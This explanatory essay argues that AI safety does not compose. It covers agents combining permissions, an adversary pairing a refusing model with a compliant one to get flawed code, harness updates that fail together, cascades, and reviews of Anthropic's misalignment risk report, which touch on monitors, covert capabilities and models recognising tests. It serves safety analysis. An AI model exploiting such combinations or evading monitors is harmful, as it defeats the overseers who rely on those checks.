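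Safety isn't compositional either, as a small example proves. A company has two AI agents. Agent one can add names to the list of approved suppliers (capability $A$) but can't move money. Agent two can pay anyone on the list (capability $B$) but can't change the list. The forbidden result, $f$, is a payment to a supplier that no person has checked. Neither agent can cause this alone, as long as people have checked everyone already on the list. Together they can, because agent one can add an unchecked supplier and agent two can then pay it.

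Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this argument into a formal framework. A rule states which capabilities, when all present, make another one available. The *closure* $\text{cl}(X)$ of a set of capabilities $X$ is everything reachable from it: start with $X$, apply every rule whose conditions are met, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure doesn't contain $f$. With the single rule that $A$ and $B$ together give $f$,

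$$\text{cl}(\{A\}) = \{A\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{B\}) = \{B\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{A, B\}) = \{A, B, f\}$$

Both agents are safe and the pair is not, which completes the proof.

The "and" in the rule is essential. If every rule had only one condition, a chain of rules would lead from a single starting capability to $f$, and an agent holding that capability could reach $f$ alone. Any counterexample in this framework therefore needs a rule with at least two conditions, and the smallest has three capabilities and one such rule.

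Spera describes the counterexample as intentionally minimal and doesn't present it as new mathematics. Logicians and computer scientists have known about this pattern for decades, and attackers have long combined harmless-looking permissions to gain forbidden ones. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also concludes that agents individually proven safe can behave unsafely as a group. It cites the security researcher McCullough's older result that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. The 2026 papers mainly add a precise statement of the problem for AI agents.

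#### When separate checks are enough

Spera's inference that better component design can't fix this kind of failure holds only if the rules stay the same. The company could change agent two's payment tool so that it refuses to pay any supplier without a person's signature. The rule that $A$ and $B$ give $f$ would then no longer hold, and the pair would be safe. This change would improve only one component, but the designer would need to know about the other to see what to improve.

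Software engineers have a systematic version of this called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They state what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees. If the guarantees cover all the assumptions, engineers can check each component separately and still draw a conclusion about the whole. In the example, agent two assumes that a person has checked everyone on the list, but agent one doesn't guarantee that. Anyone comparing the two statements could find the mismatch before either agent ran.

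Checking a combination is also easy once someone has written down the rules. The running time of Spera's algorithm grows with $n + mk$, where $n$ is the number of capabilities, $m$ the number of rules and $k$ the largest number of conditions in a rule. Checking 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three conditions each takes about 16,000 elementary steps, or a fraction of a second. But nobody has a complete list of the rules for a language model with access to email, a web browser and a company's files.

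The framework also leaves out safeguards. Removing the filter from the shop's assistant could make the assistant unsafe. But in the framework, adding capabilities can only make more things reachable, so removing something from a safe system always leaves it safe.

#### What the proofs leave open

An existence proof doesn't show how common such failures are, since the counterexample would be just as valid if only one pair of agents in a billion were unsafe. Spera reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that depended on several others at once. This shows that rules with several conditions are common, so the framework applies to ordinary tasks, but it isn't a failure rate. Comparing prices for a trip, for instance, is harmless but requires the traveller's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

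Testing the whole system is also subject to the theoretical limits. Franco and Gershenson imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent is dangerous, a checker has to predict whether the harmless program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, a checker can always find the answer, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computation.

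These results rule out a checker that works for every agent, but they don't prevent engineers from proving that a particular agent is safe, especially one designed to be easy to check. For example, the shop could prove that its refund tool never pays a customer more than £100 in total without a signature, whatever the language model does.

### How often tested combinations fail

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an early measurement of how combining models can enable misuse. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that tends to comply but often lacks the skill. In one experiment, the models had to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results of 300 test cases. The pair with the largest gain succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither of its models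 managed more than about 3 per cent alone.

The rate is rough because one language model wrote the test cases and another graded them, and all the models are now old. But grading errors can't easily explain such a large gap. Jones and colleagues also checked that one model couldn't do as well by doing both models' work.

A developer's usual evaluation of its complete system, filters included, wouldn't have caught this, because the capable model produced nothing malicious. The harm came from a larger system that included another organisation's model. That larger system changes whenever anyone releases a new model, so Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use.

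#### Updates that pass separately

Combinations can also fail when nobody intends harm. The ordinary software around an AI agent's language model is called the *harness*, and it includes the agent's memory, standing instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Some agents update their own harness as they gain experience. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether two updates that are each safe can cause problems together.

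Their introductory example resembles the supplier list. One update adds Bob to the group of people with access to listed bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but the two together do.

In the experiments, an agent based on the language model Qwen3-32B handled each request four times: with its original harness, with update one, with update two and with both. Zhang and colleagues kept a case only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and each update left it useful. They then counted the cases where the agent broke a safety rule with both updates in place:

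| Benchmark | Cases tried | Cases that passed the separate checks | Failures with both updates | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

A language model can behave differently each time it runs, so a violation in the fourth run might be due to chance. The researchers therefore read the run's records and counted a failure only if they found evidence that it depended on both updates.

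The rates differ about tenfold, partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. The AgentDojo cases concentrate on requests where the two updates could plausibly interact, while Agent Security Bench covers a much broader mixture. The Agent-SafetyBench rate means little by itself, since two failures in 11 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. For a developer who adds updates without looking for interactions, the 1.5 per cent figure is probably the better guide, though even that could be a lot for an agent that updates itself every day.

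Testing every pair of updates wouldn't be enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried sets of three, and kept only those where the agent stayed safe with no updates, with each update alone and with each pair. With all three, it failed in 15 of 138 AgentDojo cases and 3 of 578 Agent Security Bench cases.

The number of combinations soon becomes impractical. If memory, instructions and tools each have $n$ possible entries, the number of ways to combine entries from two or three of them is

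$$3n^2 + n^3$$

With ten entries each, this gives 1,300 combinations. With 100 each, it gives 1,030,000, and one new tool adds another 10,200.

Testing the complete harness on a set of tasks takes less work, but it covers only the combinations that those tasks happen to use. Bob's access to the new account could go unnoticed until Bob asks for it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore moved part of the testing to the time of use. Their monitor keeps a map of updates that might interact, and extends it only around the latest change. When all the updates in a suspicious combination become active in the same task, the monitor checks the agent's next action before the agent takes it. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27 per cent on every benchmark, and checked only 20 to 34 per cent of actions. A language model helps to identify suspicious combinations, so the monitor can miss an interaction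 that the model doesn't flag.

Large training datasets can have a similar problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass item-by-item screening and still produce a misaligned model.

#### Cascades between companies

Zhang and colleagues controlled every part of their agent, but in commercial products the parts often belong to different organisations. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes this arrangement as an AI supply chain and calls the build-up of effects along it a *cascade*.

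In their invented example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside company's classifier labels the combined messages a mental health crisis. That label triggers a crisis plan, and a language model from another organisation writes a reply to match. The employee's passing remark about stress is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

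The classifier's developer may have tested it carefully on single messages, but not on messages with a month of late-night emails attached. The language model may respond very well to real crises. Components that work on clean input can fail on the output of other components, as interpretable layers did when researchers inserted several into a model at once.

Neumann and Singh don't measure how often cascades cause harm, so their paper supports a recommendation about what to test but not an estimate of the risk. Their main practical point is that each organisation usually sees and controls only its own part, and often nobody can observe the entire chain. An auditor who tests the finished chatbot from outside would see the unwarranted report, but might not be able to tell which company should fix it.

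What counts as a component also depends on who is testing it. The chatbot's developer sees a content-moderation service as one part with an input and an output, while the company that runs the service sees a system with a language model, filters and a queue for human reviewers. The same evaluation can therefore be a system evaluation for the company and a component evaluation for the developer.

### What component tests do well

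Component tests are better than system tests at finding the cause of a problem. If the shop's assistant sends one customer another's address, the lookup tool may have returned the wrong record, or the model may have copied an address it should have left out. The filter also missed it. A system test shows only that the address leaked, while testing the tool and the model separately shows which one to repair.

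Component tests are also easy to repeat. The developer can run the filter on the same 10,000 labelled messages after every update and compare the scores. Repeating a test of the whole assistant is harder, because the reviewer may have become more careful, or bored, since the last test.

For rare failures, component tests can require far fewer trials. Suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of fraudulent emails, the model believes 20 per cent of those that get through, and the reviewer approves 5 per cent of the resulting claims. The share of fraudulent emails that succeed is then

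$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

or one in 1,000. To observe ten successful frauds, testers would have to send about 10,000 emails to the whole system. To observe ten errors by each component, they would need about 100 tests of the filter, 50 of the model and 200 of the reviewer.

The saving depends on using the right rates. A false claim that reaches the reviewer has got past the filter and the model, so it is probably more convincing than most. If the reviewer approves 5 per cent of ordinary false claims but 50 per cent of these, one fraud in 100 succeeds, ten times as many as the component tests predicted. To avoid this, the developer can test the reviewer on claims that have fooled the filter and the model.

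#### Two filters that each miss 10 per cent

A system can also be much safer than any of its parts. Suppose the shop adds a second filter and blocks an email if either filter objects. Each filter misses 10 per cent of fraudulent emails. If their misses are independent, both miss the same email with probability

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

so 1 per cent get through. If the misses are fully correlated, the second filter misses exactly the emails that the first one missed, and 10 per cent still get through. Adding it has achieved nothing.

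Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If $p$ is the miss rate of each filter and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1 - p)$$

If the two filters' misses have a correlation of only 0.3, the share of fraudulent emails that get past both rises from 1 per cent, the figure under independence, to 3.7 per cent. The share can also fall below 1 per cent if the developer designs the second filter to catch what the first one misses. If it catches all of those emails, none gets through, even if the second filter still misses 10 per cent of fraudulent emails overall.

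Testing the filters separately can't distinguish these cases, because each filter catches 90 per cent in all of them. The developer needs to run both filters on the same 1,000 fraudulent emails and count how many get past both. The expected number is 10 if the misses are independent, 37 if they have a correlation of 0.3, and 100 if they are fully correlated. This takes little more work than testing the filters separately, since it doesn't have to involve the model, the tools or the reviewer.

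Two filters built on the same language model, or trained on the same examples, probably miss many of the same fraudulent emails. Jones and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that different language models also tend to fail on the same inputs. Fraudsters also search for emails that get past both filters, so the correlation between the filters' errors may be higher than the one measured on ordinary fraud.

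A second filter also blocks more honest emails. If each filter wrongly blocks 2 per cent of them, independently of the other, the pair blocks almost 4 per cent. Redundancy protects against parts that fail, so it does not prevent the accidents Leveson describes, in which no part fails. More filters would not have stopped the three £80 refunds, for example, because the email itself contained nothing suspicious.

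### Judging the risk from a whole company's models

Testers can send the shop's assistant thousands of emails and see what happens. Nobody can test for a catastrophe this way, so developers have to argue from indirect evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to do this in detail. Misaligned models are models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and the report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from them as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

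This is an evaluation of a system in the broad sense. It covers the company's models and also the safeguards around them, including monitoring of how staff use the models, isolated environments for running them, and reviews of changes to code. The overall rating rests on eight claims, among them that:

- the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, to be good at doing harm without detection);
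- the expected harm from misalignment that the company already knows about is low;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
- safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or on training that had made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

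They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious weakness, because a "low" rating provides little evidence if the assessment would have given it either way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment would rate a low risk as "low" 95 per cent of the time and a high risk as "low" 60 per cent of the time. A "low" rating then reduces the chance of a high risk only from 10 to 6.6 per cent. If the assessment would rate a high risk as "low" just 10 per cent of the time, the same rating would reduce the chance to 1.2 per cent.

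Jurkovic and colleagues also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

A low rating that depends on limited capabilities may not last long. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, tests of what a model can do and tests of how it behaves could both be misleading for the same reason, and claims that seem to support each other would then fail together.

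An overall rating can also hide a fault in one part of a system. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk got worse retroactively after Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in a classifier for eleven months. Regular tests of that classifier might have revealed the gap much sooner than another assessment of the whole system.

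#### More access, and less to show for it

METR had much more access when it examined a different danger, that AI systems could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

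The extra evidence didn't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of what the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Readers can therefore see the evaluators' conclusion about the whole but can't check most of the reasons for it.

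Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of trust in September. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' broader safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute.

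Cotra would therefore like outside investigators to spend less time verifying companies' overall claims and more time testing specific hypotheses, with as much of the evidence as possible made public. Other companies could then try the same safety measures on their own models, and outside scientists could judge the quality of the investigators' work. Many of these hypotheses would concern a single component. For instance, one team can test whether a given monitor detects a given kind of sabotage, and another can check the result.
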